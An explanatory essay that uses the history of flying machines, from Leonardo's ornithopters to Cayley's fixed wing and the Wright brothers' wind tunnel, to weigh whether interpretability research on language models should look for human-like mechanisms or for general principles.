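# Copying a mechanism or finding its principle: what the history of flight can teach about reverse-engineering AI cognition

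## What copying a mechanism and finding a principle mean for the study of AI

Designers from Leonardo da Vinci onward drew ornithopters, aircraft that fly by flapping their wings, because birds fly that way. The aeroplanes that succeeded had fixed wings and got their thrust from a propeller. The same aerodynamic principles apply to both birds and aeroplanes, although they have almost no moving parts in common.

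Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained AI model and why it produces its outputs, may face a similar choice. They can look inside a model for the machinery of a human mind, such as beliefs, emotions and plans, or for general principles that trained networks follow, whether or not people follow them too. "Safer" and several other terms need defining before evidence can help show which route is safer. The two cases also differ in their aims. The designers of flying machines wanted to build something, and an aeroplane that flies is a success even if its builder has the wrong theory of lift. Language models already work, but their makers lack an explanation of how they do so.

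### Procedures that nobody wrote

A large language model is a neural network, a program in which layers of simple units pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, and a large model has billions of weights. Developers set the weights by training the model, not by hand. In pre-training, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, they feed the model an enormous number of examples, and when it makes mistakes an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. A language model's main task in pre-training is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. Post-training then rewards some outputs and penalises others, which helps shape the Assistant persona, the character the model enacts when it answers users.

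Developers choose the training process, and training produces the procedures the model uses. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers almost never understand the mechanisms behind the abilities they obtain. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, admits in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies its models learn "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

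In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from 2024. The model continued with "Austin". A person would probably first work out that Dallas is in Texas, then recall the capital of Texas. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised a similar sentence from its training data.

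While the model processes the prompt, its layers compute long lists of numbers called activations, which, unlike the weights, change with every input. Some pattern in the activations may appear only when the text concerns Texas. If later computation uses that pattern, the pattern is a representation of Texas. A feature is a single direction or unit in the activations that a researcher can study on its own. Individual neurons make poor features because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for part of the model, with 30 million features that are easier to interpret, and labelled features by reading the texts that activated them. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one computation. For this prompt, the substitute contained a circuit in which features for Dallas strengthened features for Texas, and the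 Texas features, together with features for "capital", strengthened the output "Austin".

A researcher could also have looked for Texas directly with a probe, a simple function that reads a chosen property from the activations. The researcher would collect many prompts, label each with the state it concerns, and fit the function to predict the label from the activations. Accurate predictions would show that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. For this reason, Sharkey and colleagues describe probes as detecting correlations, and the textbook account in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats them as clues that fall short of a mechanistic explanation.

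To learn whether the Texas pattern affects the model's answer, researchers have to interfere with it. In a causal intervention, they change an internal part of the model and record the effect. In the usual version, which *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) outlines, they disturb one location after another and take the size of the change in the output as a sign of how much each location matters. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Steering is an intervention that adds a pattern to the activations to see how behaviour changes. When the team suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and added the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

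That result would be hard to explain if the Texas pattern played no part in producing the answer. But it doesn't fully explain how the model handles the prompt, because the team also found "shortcut" reasoning alongside the two steps. The method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Feathers and aerodynamics

Even if the Dallas circuit is entirely right, it could still be like a very good description of one feather. This complaint goes back to David Marr's *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982), the opening chapter of a book on vision. The chapter argued that one must understand any information-processing device at three levels.

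Marr illustrates his three levels with a cash register. The top level, the computational one, covers what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds because addition fits the rules of shopping: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods does not affect the bill, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. Those four conditions define addition. The middle level covers the representation and the algorithm, such as Arabic numerals and the school method of adding from the right and carrying. The bottom level is the physical device. A child with a pencil may use the same algorithm as a cash register built from transistors, even though the hardware is completely different.

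Marr then compares trying to understand perception by studying only neurons to trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers: "It just cannot be done." The structure of feathers and the shapes of wings make sense only in light of aerodynamics. Marr was criticizing his own field, where physiologists of the 1950s and 1960s had found single cells that behaved like "bug detectors" in the frog's retina. These findings led many, including Marr, to expect that studying individual cells would be enough to explain perception, but by the 1970s such discoveries had become less frequent. Even finding a "grandmother cell", one that fires only when one's grandmother comes into view, would not explain why the cell is there or how to construct one. Building is again a test of understanding here, since Marr wrote that researchers who really had those answers should be able to program them on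 a computer.

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, carry the scheme over to AI and use bird flight again to explain it. With the Dallas prompt filled in, the comparison looks like this:

| Level | Bird flight | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Computational: what, and why | Staying aloft under the laws of lift, drag and thrust | Predicting the next token, because training rewarded it |
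| Algorithmic: by what procedure | A pattern of flapping, or soaring | Dallas, then Texas, then Austin |
| Implementation: in what material | Feathers, muscle and bone | Weights and activations |

The top row can help predict a model's behavior. Developers know a language model's training objective exactly, and Ku and colleagues recount how McCoy and others used it to predict that a next-token predictor should do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where commonness ought to be irrelevant. When asked to count the letters in a list, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. The number 30 presumably appears more often in writing. GPT-4 is an old model and the figures will have changed, but the example still shows how the training objective can explain a strange error without anyone examining the model's internals.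 It doesn't explain how the model counts.

A mechanism is the particular parts and steps by which one system produces an effect, so it belongs to Marr's lower two levels. A principle is a general relation that explains the effect in many systems, whatever their parts. Most principles belong to the computational level, but superposition may be an exception. This hypothesis concerns representation, and holds that networks represent more features than they have coordinates by letting the features' directions overlap. If it is true of many networks, it is a principle too.

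Marr's levels do not supply any answers by themselves. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that without some interpretation of the activations, one can only label the vectors "the representation" and the whole run of the network "the algorithm", which is true but explains nothing. Current methods have gone somewhat further, but *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), which sorts them roughly by Marr's levels, judges that they explain only processes simpler than the high-level abilities of most interest.

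### The wrong template and the wrong level

A researcher can miss a principle by assuming that a model works as a human mind does. The assumption is tempting because the model's text looks human. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of articles and found that human-like terminology was common and growing. They think the assumptions behind it are often useful but may limit research. There is good evidence that models can perform similarly to humans while using different methods. Sharkey and colleagues cite image classifiers that recognise elephants more by the texture of the hide than by shape, and others that identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them.

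The human template also misleads in the opposite direction, when people dismiss a model's solution because humans solve the problem differently. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) call this habit "mechanistic chauvinism" in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. In their example, a model that has memorised a table of sums cannot add, since it fails on new ones, but a model with a general algorithm can, even if no human has ever used that algorithm. They accept human abilities as a first template for the search, but not as a requirement.

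Even a researcher with no human assumptions can make a different mistake, which is to work at the wrong level and catalogue parts without learning what they are for. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) criticises many studies for stopping once they have located a component with a causal effect on behaviour. It cites work on factual recall in which researchers had located the layers that carry a fact, but intervening on those layers did not reliably edit the fact. Neuroscience had a similar problem with the effort to map every connection in the brain, and the paper quotes a verdict that this effort "overpromised and underdelivered". A catalogue of thirty million labelled features could disappoint in the same way.

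The distinction between mechanism and principle is separate from the distinction between human and non-human. Bayesian inference, the rule for revising the probability of a hypothesis in the light of evidence, is an example. Psychologists have used it for decades to explain human perception, categorisation and language. Ku and colleagues propose it for language models as well, because predicting text well requires implicit inferences about the events the text describes. If they are right, a principle from psychology applies to language models because people and models face a similar problem, and the model need not be a copy of a person.

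The idea is useful even where the model falls short of it. For any two events, coherent probabilities satisfy

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

GPT-4's judgments and people's both depart systematically from zero, in qualitatively similar ways. This similarity is suggestive, but it is weak evidence of a shared mechanism because two systems can agree at the computational level while using different representations and search strategies. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) makes this point in Marr's terms.

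### Starting from the concept or from the parts

Interpretability researchers describe their work as top-down or bottom-up. Top-down interpretability starts from a hypothesis or concept that the researcher has chosen and looks for it in the model. Bottom-up interpretability, which many researchers call "mechanistic interpretability", starts from the model's own parts and patterns and then asks what they do. *Representation Engineering* (Zou et al., 2023) popularized the term "top-down" in AI. It argued that its approach was no more applied mechanistic interpretability than biology is applied chemistry, and that the field needs both directions. The word "mechanistic" is also used in other ways. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) counts four uses, the narrowest of which requires a causal claim, while the broadest covers the whole field.

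Top-down work need not use a human template. A researcher can propose an algorithm that no person would follow, then try to align it with the network in the way that *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes. But much top-down work does start from human psychology. *UniCog* (2026), for example, searches models for dimensions that match distinct "cognitive abilities". Bottom-up work also involves prior ideas, because researchers choose which components to examine and which behaviour to explain, as Vilas and colleagues stress. Researchers also label what they find in human terms, such as "Texas" for a direction in a space of numbers.

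Researchers working top-down can find what they were looking for even when some other mechanism would have produced the same observations. Bottom-up studies usually begin with small networks and simple tasks, and their results may not carry over to large networks. The two approaches overlap in practice, and the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) notes that some standard bottom-up interventions could also count as very fine-grained top-down ones. It also credits top-down methods with changing behaviour more quickly and controllably, without a full understanding of the underlying circuits. That is enough for an engineer who wants to change the behaviour, but less useful to someone who wants to know what the model was doing.

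Neither direction guarantees identifiability, meaning that the available evidence singles out one explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* reports a 2025 result that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits.

### What "safer" means

All of these methods produce some false beliefs. Here, one method is safer than another if it is less likely to leave a false belief that survives testing, so safety depends largely on the tests. Vilas and colleagues borrow the idea of a severe test, which would very probably expose a false claim, and suggest trying interpretability methods on systems whose design is already known.

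The source of the hypotheses also matters. Suppose a test passes 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. If half of a researcher's guesses are true, one in ten of the claims that pass will be false. If only one guess in ten is true, half of the claims that pass the same test will be false. A bad template for hypotheses can therefore raise the share of false findings even when researchers test carefully. A good template still can't make up for a test that nearly every claim passes.

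The false beliefs take several forms, which the Dallas prompt can illustrate. A researcher might train a probe that reads "Texas" from the activations of a model that had only memorised the sentence, and wrongly conclude that the model used a Texas step. Or the researcher might suppress the Texas features, find that the model still answers "Austin" because of a shortcut, and wrongly conclude that the Texas step never existed. It is often hard to establish that a mechanism is absent. When Lindsey and colleagues studied how the same model writes rhyming verse, they found features for planned rhyme words in about half the poems. For the rest, they could not tell whether the model had no plan or their tool had failed to capture it.

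The remaining error is to extend a true finding to cases where it fails. Evidence that a model reasons in two steps about Dallas does not show that it does so for every capital, or that every model does. Even networks that differ only in their random starting weights can learn different algorithms. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases existence proofs and describe them as a sample biased by what their tools can detect.

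## The historical record: flying machines from Roger Bacon to the Wright brothers

Histories of the ornithopter often begin with Roger Bacon, a thirteenth-century English scholar. In a letter about the powers of art and nature, he listed machines he believed people could build, such as ships that one man could guide and cars that needed no animal to pull them. Bacon's *In the Cloud*, a modern translation of part of the letter, describes the flying machine in one sentence: a man sits in the middle of the device and turns a crank, and artificial wings beat the air like a bird's. The translation is dated c. 1260, but the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science dates the letter to the 1270s.

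The passage contains no drawing or dimensions, and no design by Bacon survives elsewhere. He claimed to know the other machines at first hand, but admitted that he had never seen the flying one or met anyone who had. He knew only "a wise man who has thought out the artifice". The letter is therefore evidence that a learned man of the time expected people to fly by flapping, but not that anyone had tried it. Francis Bacon, the philosopher of induction, lived some three centuries later.

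Leonardo da Vinci drew a design for a flying machine in about 1490, on folio 80r of the notebook that historians call Paris Manuscript B. Fehrenbach (2013), in *Taking Flight*, describes an enormous dish that the pilot enters by ladder. Inside it, cranks, cylinders, pedals and pulleys connect the pilot's body to four very large wings. The pilot works the pedals with his feet, turns the cranks with his arms and uses his head as a piston. In his notes for the page, given in English in Discovering da Vinci's *Flying Machine*, Leonardo put the force at two hundred pounds from the head and two hundred from the hands, "and this is what the man weighs". The wings were to span forty braccia, or roughly 24 metres.

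A force equal to the pilot's weight would hold the pilot up if there were something solid to push against. Air gives way, so the wings must keep driving fresh air downwards, and the pilot has to supply the force at a certain speed throughout the flight. Leonardo knew that speed mattered and repeatedly called for a rapid stroke in his notes. But he had no measure of power that combined force and speed, so he could not work out that his pilot would have too little of it.

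Fehrenbach points out that the drawing and its text deal only with getting the machine off the ground. The pilot is too busy to look around, the dish blocks the view below, and there is no way to steer. Leonardo did consider balance on folio 74v of the same manuscript, where he proposed lowering one wing faster than the other to stay level, as the bird called the kite does. He also advised trying the machine over a lake, with a long wineskin around the pilot's waist in case of a fall.

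He planned a test of a single wing. The builder would fix a wing of cane, pasteboard and net above a plank weighing two hundred pounds and drive the wing down quickly with a lever. If the plank rose, the wing was good enough, and if it did not, Leonardo's advice was "do not lose any more time". It is unclear how much of this he carried out. Toronto Public Library's *Flight* reports no evidence that a flight he planned in Milan in the mid-1490s took place, but the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Epilogue* refers to practical trials that failed. Google Arts & Culture's *The myth of Leonardo and Flight*, written with help from the library that owns many of the drawings, suggests that a few of the flapping designs were stage machinery for simulating wingbeats.

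### What Leonardo learned from the kite

Peter Jakab, a curator at the Smithsonian's air and space museum, observes in an essay for the Fondazione Bracco that most of these designs came before Leonardo had studied birds seriously. That study began with the Codex on the Flight of Birds of 1505. The early ornithopters thus copied the flapping that anyone can see. When Leonardo looked more closely, he noticed how much of the time some birds fly without flapping.

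Leonardo's favourite example was the kite, a bird of prey. *Treatise upon the Flight of Birds*, a set of translated extracts from the codex, describes how the kite beats its wings little and looks for wind. On a still day it flaps several times to gain height, then rests during a long glide. Fehrenbach adds that Leonardo studied the kite's tail with particular care, because he thought it kept the bird from tipping over and softened its landings. Leonardo now wanted the pilot free from the waist up, so that he could balance the machine by shifting position, as one does in a boat.

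On a sheet from about the same time, now in a separate collection, the Codex Atlanticus, Leonardo described the limit he had reached. In the translation that Fehrenbach quotes, a human can reproduce all of a bird's movements but not its strength, "being limited only to the balancing movements". Giacomelli (1930), in *The Aerodynamics of Leonardo Da Vinci*, translates the line in the same sense. The version on Discovering da Vinci means nearly the opposite: balance is the one thing the machine lacks. The first reading fits better with the gliders Leonardo was drawing by then, although in the next lines he worries that a pilot will balance less finely than a bird.

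Historians also disagree about how fully Leonardo gave up flapping. According to Museo Galileo's *Water as Microscope of Nature*, he had abandoned human-powered flapping by the time of the codex, and Fehrenbach says he had done so "almost completely". Jakab thinks he never lost his preoccupation with it, and the Max Planck Institute calls the machine in the codex a muscle-driven ornithopter. The disagreement may partly concern what to call the late designs. Google Arts & Culture's *Between dream and invention* describes a large jointed wing that would glide on the wind while the pilot moved parts of it with control lines. One historian could reasonably call that a glider with controls and another an ornithopter that pauses its flapping, but under either name the design shows that Leonardo's attention had moved from force to balance.

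In his last notes on birds, Leonardo described a mechanism accurately without finding its principle. Richardson (2018), in *Leonardo da Vinci's Discovery of the Dynamic Soaring by Birds*, found in a notebook of about 1513 to 1515 the first known account of the manoeuvre that albatrosses use to cross oceans with hardly a wingbeat. The bird climbs facing the wind, turns, descends with the wind behind it, and turns again. Leonardo drew this correctly, but he explained the climb as the wind getting under the bird like a wedge and lifting it.

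In a steady wind the wedge would not work, because nothing would replace the energy that the bird loses to drag. The energy comes from the increase of wind speed with height, as the physicist Lord Rayleigh explained in 1883. Suppose the wind blows faster by W above a certain level. A bird that climbs through this level into the wind gains W in airspeed. If it then turns and descends through the level with the wind behind it, it gains W again, for a total of 2W per circle. If W is 5 metres per second, the bird gains 10 metres per second per circle, and it can keep soaring as long as it loses no more than that to drag.

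Leonardo had noted elsewhere that the wind is stronger higher up, but he never mentioned this in his notes on the manoeuvre. Rayleigh's relation does not depend on feathers or muscles, so it also applies to machines. Richardson reports that pilots have used the manoeuvre to fly radio-controlled gliders at 244 metres per second, while the speed of wandering albatrosses levels off at around 20.

### How much power level flight takes

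Better knowledge of birds would not have saved the machine of 1490, because its pilot was too weak. The reason is easiest to see with a glider in still air. It keeps up its speed by losing height, so gravity does the work of overcoming drag. To fly level instead, the aircraft needs some other source of energy to do that work. The power required is at least

P = m × g × v,

where m is the mass of the aircraft and pilot, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and v is the speed at which the aircraft would sink if it were gliding. For 100 kilograms sinking at 1 metre per second, P is 100 × 9.81 × 1, or 981 watts. The real figure is higher, since wings and propellers waste some of the effort and climbing takes more.

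The English inventor George Cayley equated one horsepower with the steady labour of six men, or about 124 watts each. A trained cyclist today can hold perhaps 300 watts for an hour. The shortfall is much smaller over a few seconds, because people can exceed their steady output several times over in a short burst. Cayley reckoned that a man of 154 pounds running upstairs could raise himself 8 feet per second, or about 1,670 watts, though that estimate looks high.

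A pilot who can supply only 300 watts can keep a 100-kilogram machine aloft only if it sinks no faster than about 30 centimetres per second in a glide. This requires very large, light wings. In 2010 a team from the University of Toronto came close enough with Snowbird, a human-powered ornithopter made of carbon fibre, balsa and foam. Its span was 32 metres, wider than Leonardo's wings, yet it weighed only 42 kilograms. A car towed it into the air, and the pilot, Todd Reichert, kept it flying for almost 20 seconds by pumping a bar with his feet. It covered 145 metres, and the team's measurements confirmed that it could sustain flight once aloft.

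Other piloted ornithopters had similarly short flights. One designed by the German Alexander Lippisch covered 250 to 300 metres in 1929, but its flight also began with a tow, and critics suspected it was a long glide. In 2006 Yves Rousseau of France flew 64 metres on his 212th attempt. On the next attempt a wing broke, and the crash left him paralysed.

The most informative case is a flapping-wing aircraft that Adalbert Schmid flew near Munich in 1942. It travelled 900 metres under human power. Schmid then fitted it with a three-horsepower motorcycle engine (about 2,200 watts), and it made flights of up to 15 minutes. This is close to a controlled comparison, because Schmid changed the power source but kept the flapping wings. It shows that flapping wings can carry a person, but not for long on that person's own strength.

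Flapping also suits a human-sized aircraft less well than it suits a rook. Cayley noticed that a small bird beats its wings so quickly that its body is still rising from one stroke when the next begins. A large wing moving at the same speed takes longer to come down and return, so a large machine sinks further between strokes. Cayley suggested remedies, such as two sets of wings that beat alternately, but each would have made the machine more complicated.

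### Cayley's separation of lift from propulsion

Cayley was a Yorkshire landowner with a good scientific education. According to the Royal Aeronautical Society, by 1799 he had recognised that an aircraft needs lift to balance its weight and thrust to overcome its drag. MadeHow's *George Cayley* describes his design from that year, which had a fixed wing and a tail but used paddles for propulsion. In 1804 he flew a model glider that had a paper kite for a wing.

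Cayley's essay *On Aerial Navigation* (1809–1810) begins by reducing the problem of flight to how to "make a surface support a given weight" by applying power to the resistance of the air. This definition does not include flapping, although flapping is still one possible way to apply the power.

He next considered a bird at a moment when its wings are still. Large birds often skim along level for some time without a wingbeat. If the wing meets the air at a small angle θ, the air pushes on it with a force F at right angles to its surface. Cayley split this force into two parts. The upward part, F cos θ, supports the weight of the bird, and the backward part, F sin θ, slows it down. To keep going at the same height, the bird would need a forward pull of

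T = W × tan θ,

where W is its weight. For a man and machine weighing 200 pounds and a wing at 6 degrees, the pull is only 21 pounds.

He then needed to know how large the wing should be and how fast it should move. He spun a plate of one square foot on an arm five feet long and timed it to find the resistance of the air at different speeds. He also weighed birds and measured their wings. The rook was a convenient standard because it has about one square foot of surface for each pound of weight and skims at about 34.5 feet per second. On that basis, the 200-pound machine would need about 200 square feet of wing and a speed of 35 feet per second.

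Cayley then separated lift from propulsion. He imagined the machine held by a cord in a wind of 35 feet per second, like a toy kite. The wind would support it, and the cord would carry a tension of 21 pounds. Pulling the machine at the same speed through still air would have the same effect, and so would "any other propelling power" acting in that direction. The wing could therefore stay fixed, and a builder could choose any source of propulsion.

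Multiplying 21 pounds by 35 feet per second gives about 997 watts, which by Cayley's reckoning was the steady work of eight men, so he looked for an engine. He estimated that a light one-horsepower steam engine, with coal and water for an hour, would weigh 163 pounds. He also considered engines that burned gas or inflammable powder in a cylinder. The 21 pounds excludes the drag of the body and framework, which he set aside for the moment. A large glider he had built came down at about 18 degrees, which implies roughly three times as much drag for its weight as he had calculated.

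Cayley argued against flapping wings for lift but not for propulsion, so Mississippi State University's *Writings of Sir George Cayley* is only partly right to present the essay as an argument against the ornithopter. In the 1810 part, he estimated that only about a third of a bird's wing drives it forward, while the rest holds it up. He predicted that large aircraft would separate these functions, with a "fixed sail" for lift and a smaller moving surface for propulsion. But he wanted the moving surface to beat obliquely like a bird's wing, because he calculated that this would be more than ten times as effective as a stroke like an oar's.

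Watching birds also helped Cayley reject a false principle. According to the standard theory, which goes back to Newton, the force on a tilted plate is proportional to the square of the sine of its angle. At 6 degrees this gives about 1% of the force on a plate that faces the stream squarely. The French Academy had measured 40% in experiments. A designer who trusted the theory would have thought the machine needed about 37 times as much wing, and would probably have given up. Cayley dismissed the theory because of the experiments, and he thought any attentive observer of birds could see that wings at very small angles give plenty of support. He offered an explanation of why curved wings work so well, but added that it "may or may not be the true theory".

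### Lilienthal's wings and the Wright brothers' controls

Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, measured curved wings much more thoroughly. Smithsonian Magazine's *How We Lifted Flight from Bird Evolution* (2020) credits him with the first real attempts at flight based on intense study of birds. He mounted flat and curved surfaces on a rotating arm, and later in the natural wind, and recorded the forces at a range of angles. He published the results in 1889 as *Birdflight as the Basis of Aviation*. At small angles, a gently curved surface gave much more lift than a flat one of the same size. It gave some lift even when the line from its front edge to its back edge was parallel to the airflow. Others could use his tables to calculate a wing's lift before building it.

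Lilienthal did the most to show what a fixed wing could do, with the curved-wing gliders he flew in the 1890s. He still expected to get thrust by flapping, and he was working on an ornithopter when he died after a glider crash in August 1896.

Lilienthal steered by swinging his body from side to side. This works less well as the aircraft gets heavier, because the pilot becomes a smaller part of the total weight. Wilbur and Orville Wright treated control as a separate problem, and practised on gliders before they added an engine. In wing-warping, their best-known device, the pilot twisted the wings so that one side met the air at a steeper angle than the other. The steeper side produced more lift and rose, and the aircraft banked into a turn. A movable surface in front raised or lowered the nose, and from 1902 a movable rudder at the back helped control turns.

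The idea of twisting the wings came partly from birds, but accounts differ on how. Invention & Technology's *An Airplane Is Not A Bird* calls the method "bird-derived". Smithsonian Magazine says the brothers worked out the idea first and then confirmed it by watching vultures circle. Orville's recollection favours the second account. He compared learning the secret of flight from a bird to learning a trick from a magician, because a person who already knows the trick sees things that others miss. The brothers may have used the vultures more to check the idea than to find it.

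The gliders of 1900 and 1901 lifted much less than the brothers had calculated. Their formula was

lift = k × S × V² × C,

where S is the area of the wing, V the airspeed, and C a number from Lilienthal's tables that depends on the wing's shape and angle. The constant k gives the pressure of air on a flat plate that faces it squarely, and most builders used a value from the eighteenth-century engineer John Smeaton. A disappointing glider could not show the brothers which part was wrong. The tables might be in error, or the constant, or the brothers might have applied the tables to a wing of the wrong shape. This is a problem of identifiability, because the same shortfall would follow from any of these mistakes.

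They resolved it in the autumn of 1901 with a wooden wind tunnel about six feet long, in which they compared roughly two hundred small model wings. Their balances did not depend on Smeaton's constant, so they could check Lilienthal's tables separately. His numbers were reasonable for the wing shape he had tested. Combining the tunnel results with measurements from the gliders, they concluded that the constant was about 50 percent too high. They also learned that a long, narrow wing does better than a short, broad one of the same area, and they changed the next glider accordingly.

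Cayley's 1809 essay quotes Smeaton's finding that air moving at 21 feet per second presses on a square foot with a force of one pound. Cayley's own measurements put the speed at 23.6. The Wright brothers' constant corresponds to about 25.5, so Cayley's figure was closer to theirs than Smeaton's was, but builders went on using Smeaton's wrong constant for another ninety years.

For thrust, the brothers used propellers, which they designed as wings that travel in a spiral. The same data on lift served for both, although no bird has anything like a propeller. Their engine of about 12 horsepower gave some thirty times what a trained cyclist can hold for an hour. They flew on 17 December 1903. The designs divide the work of flying in increasingly separate ways:

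| Designer | Lift | Propulsion | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo, about 1490 | Flapping wings | The same flapping wings | None on folio 80r |
| Cayley, 1809–1810 | Fixed surface | Smaller surface with a wing-like stroke, driven by an engine | Rudder |
| Lilienthal, 1890s | Fixed, curved wings | None in the gliders; flapping in the planned machine | Shifting the pilot's weight |
| Wright brothers, 1903 | Fixed, curved wings | Engine and propellers | Twisting wings, front elevator, rear rudder |

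### Did copying birds hold designers back?

The usual moral, which AI researchers have since borrowed, is that people failed to fly because they copied birds. John Lienhard, in the University of Houston's *The Airplane as a Bird*, says that copying birds "kept us on the ground for a long time". In Smithsonian Magazine, Jakab likewise calls flapping the stumbling block. The palaeontologist Matthew Carrano says there that birds are hard to copy because their flight is extremely sophisticated and evolution was not directed at producing an efficient flyer.

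Invention & Technology makes the case in most detail, with examples from after 1903. Many early aircraft lacked a vertical tail because birds have none. Birds can do without one because they constantly adjust their wings, bodies and tails, which a rigid aeroplane cannot do. For more than a decade, most designers also used thin wings with concave undersides, like a bird's. These wings had no room for a deep internal beam, so they needed struts and wires, which added drag. When designers tried thicker wings with flat undersides, they could make them strong enough without external supports.

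These examples show designers keeping a bird-like feature and later doing better without it, but they are weaker evidence that copying birds caused the delay. Experiments also supported the thin wing, because early wind tunnels tested small models at low speeds, where thin wings do perform better. Builders then applied this result to full-sized wings, where it no longer held. Invention & Technology also concedes that one improvement, making the outer skin of an aircraft carry the load, had to wait for suitable materials.

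The earlier history fits the moral badly. Leonardo took first flapping and then gliding from birds, so his progress came from copying a different part of their behaviour. His ornithopters cannot have held back many later inventors either. Jakab notes that private owners kept the notebooks hidden until after 1800, and the bird codex appeared in print only in 1893, four years after Lilienthal's book. For the same reason, his better ideas about gliding cannot have helped Cayley. Cayley's own influence is easier to establish, since On Verticality's *Sir George Cayley and the Science of Aviation* quotes Wilbur Wright as saying that Cayley took the science of flying further than anyone before him.

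The Wrights copied birds selectively, keeping the curved wing and the twisting wingtip but dropping flapping. They put the elevator in front of the wing, although a bird's tail is at the back, and most later designers moved it behind the wing. Hinged flaps called ailerons eventually replaced wing-warping, though they work on the same principle of giving one side more lift than the other.

The more successful designers took one feature at a time and measured it. Lilienthal tested the curved wing on a rotating arm, and it did well. Human-powered flapping does badly once the required power is calculated. Birds were a good source of features to try, but designers could not learn from birds alone which features would still be useful on a heavier machine with an engine.

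### What a single case can show

The aeroplane shows that a machine can fly without copying a bird's mechanism. Copying a natural mechanism can still help, as it did with the curved wing. Builders used curved wings successfully before anyone had a satisfactory theory of why they worked, since the modern mathematical theory of lift took shape only between about 1902 and the end of the 1910s. Reliable measurements and a clear division of the problem were enough for the Wrights to build an aeroplane.

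One case cannot show how often each approach succeeds. That would require counting the inventors who copied birds and those who did not, including the many who failed and left no record. Some designs that did not copy birds failed too. Three folios after the ornithopter, Leonardo drew a large linen screw, which copies no animal, and predicted that it would rise into the air if turned fast enough. A human crew could not have supplied the power for it either.

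It is also hard to tell from the historical record which change made the Wrights' success possible in 1903. Cayley had separated lift from propulsion almost a century earlier, but he had no engine light enough to use the idea. By the time the Wrights began, petrol engines had improved greatly, and the brothers also had Lilienthal's tables and a new method of control. If light engines had appeared in 1810, a clumsier design might have flown first, perhaps even one with flapping wings like Schmid's, a design that later flew.

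These examples all concern building machines, but the episode closest to interpretability is a small one in which Cayley tried to explain a machine that somebody else had made. He published his essay in 1809 because he had read that a watchmaker in Vienna named Degen had raised himself into the air with mechanical wings. The report gave almost no details, so Cayley worked out how the machine might operate, with a seated man moving two large surfaces back and forth in turn, and printed a diagram. The next year he admitted that he might be "altogether mistaken" and wrote that his only reason for attributing this mechanism to Degen was that a properly built machine of that kind would succeed.

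The published reports had left out a balloon, which carried most of Degen's weight. Cayley had inferred a mechanism from its supposed ability to produce the lift, but the balloon had produced most of it. Cutting the balloon loose would have shown this, but Cayley had only the reports to go on.

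## Reasoning by analogy: what AI researchers took from flight, and where the comparison fails

Computer scientists have used the ornithopter as a warning since at least January 1968, when the British pioneer Maurice Wilkes published the lecture "Computers Then and Now". In a passage reproduced on AZ Quotes, Wilkes says that animals and machines work on very different principles, and that engineers who took inspiration from animals usually went wrong, as the flapping machines show. An essay in a 1977 anthology from the magazine Creative Computing agrees that inventors wasted much effort on flapping, but attributes success to understanding the natural laws that govern a bird's flight.

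If Wilkes is right, an engineer has nothing to learn from a bird, whereas the essay implies that an engineer who can tell the bird's principles from its mechanism can learn a good deal.

### Hayes and Ford against the Turing test

Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford made a much fuller argument from flight in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995). They criticized the game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges written messages with two hidden players and has to decide which is which. In the familiar version, one player is a person and the other is a machine, which does well if the judge often mistakes it for the person. Some AI researchers had adopted success at this game as the long-term goal of their field.

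Hayes and Ford thought the Turing test was a bad experiment as well as a bad goal. A machine passes when the judge detects no difference, but the judge may have asked the wrong questions. The test also can't measure partial progress, because a player who gives the wrong impression in a tenth of what it says will almost always lose.

Hayes and Ford then imagined a Turing test for flight, which a machine would pass if nobody could tell it from a bird by watching it fly. No aeroplane would pass. Aeroplanes can fly at three times the speed of sound, but Hayes and Ford doubted that one would ever land on a branch. Aviation has failed by this standard, and they believed the field of AI was dismissing its own successes in the same way. Critics called expert systems, programs that apply specialist knowledge to one narrow field, "brittle" because they worked only in that field, but most machines do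 only the job they were built for and are rarely criticised for it.

In their account, flight advanced quickly once engineers stopped imitating nature, set separate goals such as lift and lateral stability, and met each by any means available. They wanted the same for the study of cognition. Psychology would correspond to the study of natural flight, AI to aeronautical engineering, and computer science to aerodynamics. Computer science would provide explanations that hold for both nervous systems and electronic computers.

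Hayes and Ford also defended the early copiers. When nobody knew how birds stayed up, it made sense to copy as much of the bird as possible, if only to learn which parts were essential. Interpretability researchers are arguably closer to the early copiers' position than to the Wright brothers', so this defense is more relevant to them than Hayes and Ford's main argument.

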